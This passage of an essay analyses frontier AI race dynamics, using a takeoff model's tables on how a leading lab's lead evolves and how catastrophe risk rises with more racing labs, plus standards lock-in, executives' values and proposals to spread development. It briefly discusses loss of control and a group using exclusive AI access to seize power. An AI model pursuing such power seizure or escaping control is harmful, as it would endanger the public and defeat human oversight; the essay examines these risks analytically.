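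Gan's model of takeoff gives an idea of this effect's size. In the model, research becomes ten times as productive during takeoff, so a lab at full speed needs about 15 months to get halfway up the capability scale and only three more to reach the top. Suppose a rival always has as many chips as the leader but enters takeoff three months later. Applying Gan's equations to both labs gives the following.

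| Months since the leader entered takeoff | Leader's progress | Rival's progress | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4% | 0% | 4 |
| 9 | 18% | 12% | 6 |
| 15 | 49% | 38% | 11 |
| 18 | 100% | 71% | 29 |

The gap in capability becomes seven times as large, yet the rival's lag shrinks from three months at the start to about five weeks at the finish. The lag shrinks because computing power keeps growing, so the rival goes through each stage with more chips than the leader had at that stage. The units of the capability scale are somewhat arbitrary, so the table can't show how much more the leader could do in practice.

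The leader's lead in time grows if it also has more chips. A rival that starts three months late with half as many chips finishes five months late. The leader might get more chips by using its better models to earn more money and outbid others. It could also keep its best models private so that rivals could not train on their outputs.

Imitation, by contrast, helps rivals catch up. The typical leading model has held first place for about seven weeks. Gan's equations leave out everything a rival could learn from the leader, and if that learning continued through takeoff, the rival would finish even sooner than the equations predict. But past leads are an uncertain guide, because most date from a period when people did most of the research and companies released their best models to the public.

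A lead of five weeks or five months may give a lab more power to cause a catastrophe than to prevent one. Alignment research may take years, so a careful company with a five-week lead could not do much extra safety work before a rival caught up. But a group with exclusive access to superhuman hacking might need less than five weeks to disable a government's communications.

### Choices that become standards

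A lab can also have lasting influence without staying ahead, if others adopt its choices. In November 2024, Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to other software. OpenAI and Google both announced support for it within five months. Developers then built tools around it, which made it harder to replace.

Safety rules can spread in a similar way. The companies that signed the accord agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and Mascellino reports that the accord allows its measures to become law later. If that happens, six companies will have helped write rules for competitors that had no part in them. This issue had already caused friction in August 2026, when leading companies and the White House agreed on a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. Smaller labs were unhappy that Washington kept the rules private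 (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*).

However, a standard can last even if its author was replaceable. Every company that wanted its models to use other software needed a protocol, so another lab would probably have published one if Anthropic hadn't. If that lab's design would have been similar, Anthropic's counterfactual influence was small. Companies can also reject a standard they find too burdensome, as what happened to Anthropic's promise to pause suggests.

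The case that each decision-maker has unusual power is stronger for choices that are easy to copy, hard to change later and not obvious in advance. One example might be a rule about whose instructions an AI system follows when its owner and user disagree. If every lab copied the first reasonable answer and then used earlier models to help train later ones, that answer could persist even if no lab ever dominated the others. This lock-in would be weaker than the kind Bostrom feared, because people could still agree to change the rule, but it would also take much less power to bring about.

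### Leaders with different values

Even if several labs would reach a capability at about the same time, which one gets there first matters if their leaders would use it differently. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, rejects the idea that building AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, and says that Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded that building AI safely was impossible.

Karpf considers Amodei sincere, but not Altman or Musk. He also thinks that good intentions warp in predictable ways and that emerging technologies develop in whatever direction makes money. If he is right, sincere and cynical leaders will end up making similar decisions, because customers and investors reward both for the same things.

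Competition seems to leave the companies some freedom. For example, DeepSeek gave away R1's weights, and Anthropic turned away Chinese-owned customers. Jones and Olken's study of heads of state suggests that leaders' values should matter most where competition constrains them least.

A long lead would make a leader's values more important and harder to predict. A chief executive who behaves well while rivals, regulators and staff are watching may behave differently once none of them can interfere. Karpf would prefer to depend less on any executive's character. He cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the agency could do much more to hold AI companies liable for the harm their products cause.

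### Spreading power among more companies

One way to keep too few people from controlling advanced AI is to spread its development across more groups. Axios' *First look* describes a plan for this that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. The United States and China would agree to a "verified slowdown", and superintelligence would not arrive until 2040. Companies in several countries would develop it slowly alongside one another. They would publish everything except their model weights, so outsiders could check their work and no group could gain a secret lead.

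Having more companies would make a coup by any one of them harder, but more companies would also have to sign an agreement, and competition could be more dangerous if the agreement failed. In Gan's model, the industry's total hazard at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of labs, so when another lab joins, each lab counts a smaller share of that hazard as its own. Each lab also has one more rival to beat.

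| Number of racing labs | Computing power each spends on capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 75% |
| 4 or 5 | 95% | 81% |

If each lab instead adds a fixed amount of danger, labs don't necessarily race harder as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated. Gan's figures cover only accidents and loss of control, not the risk that a small group will seize power. Merging the labs into a single project would end the race between them, but would also give the project's leaders the kind of exclusive access that Forethought warns about.
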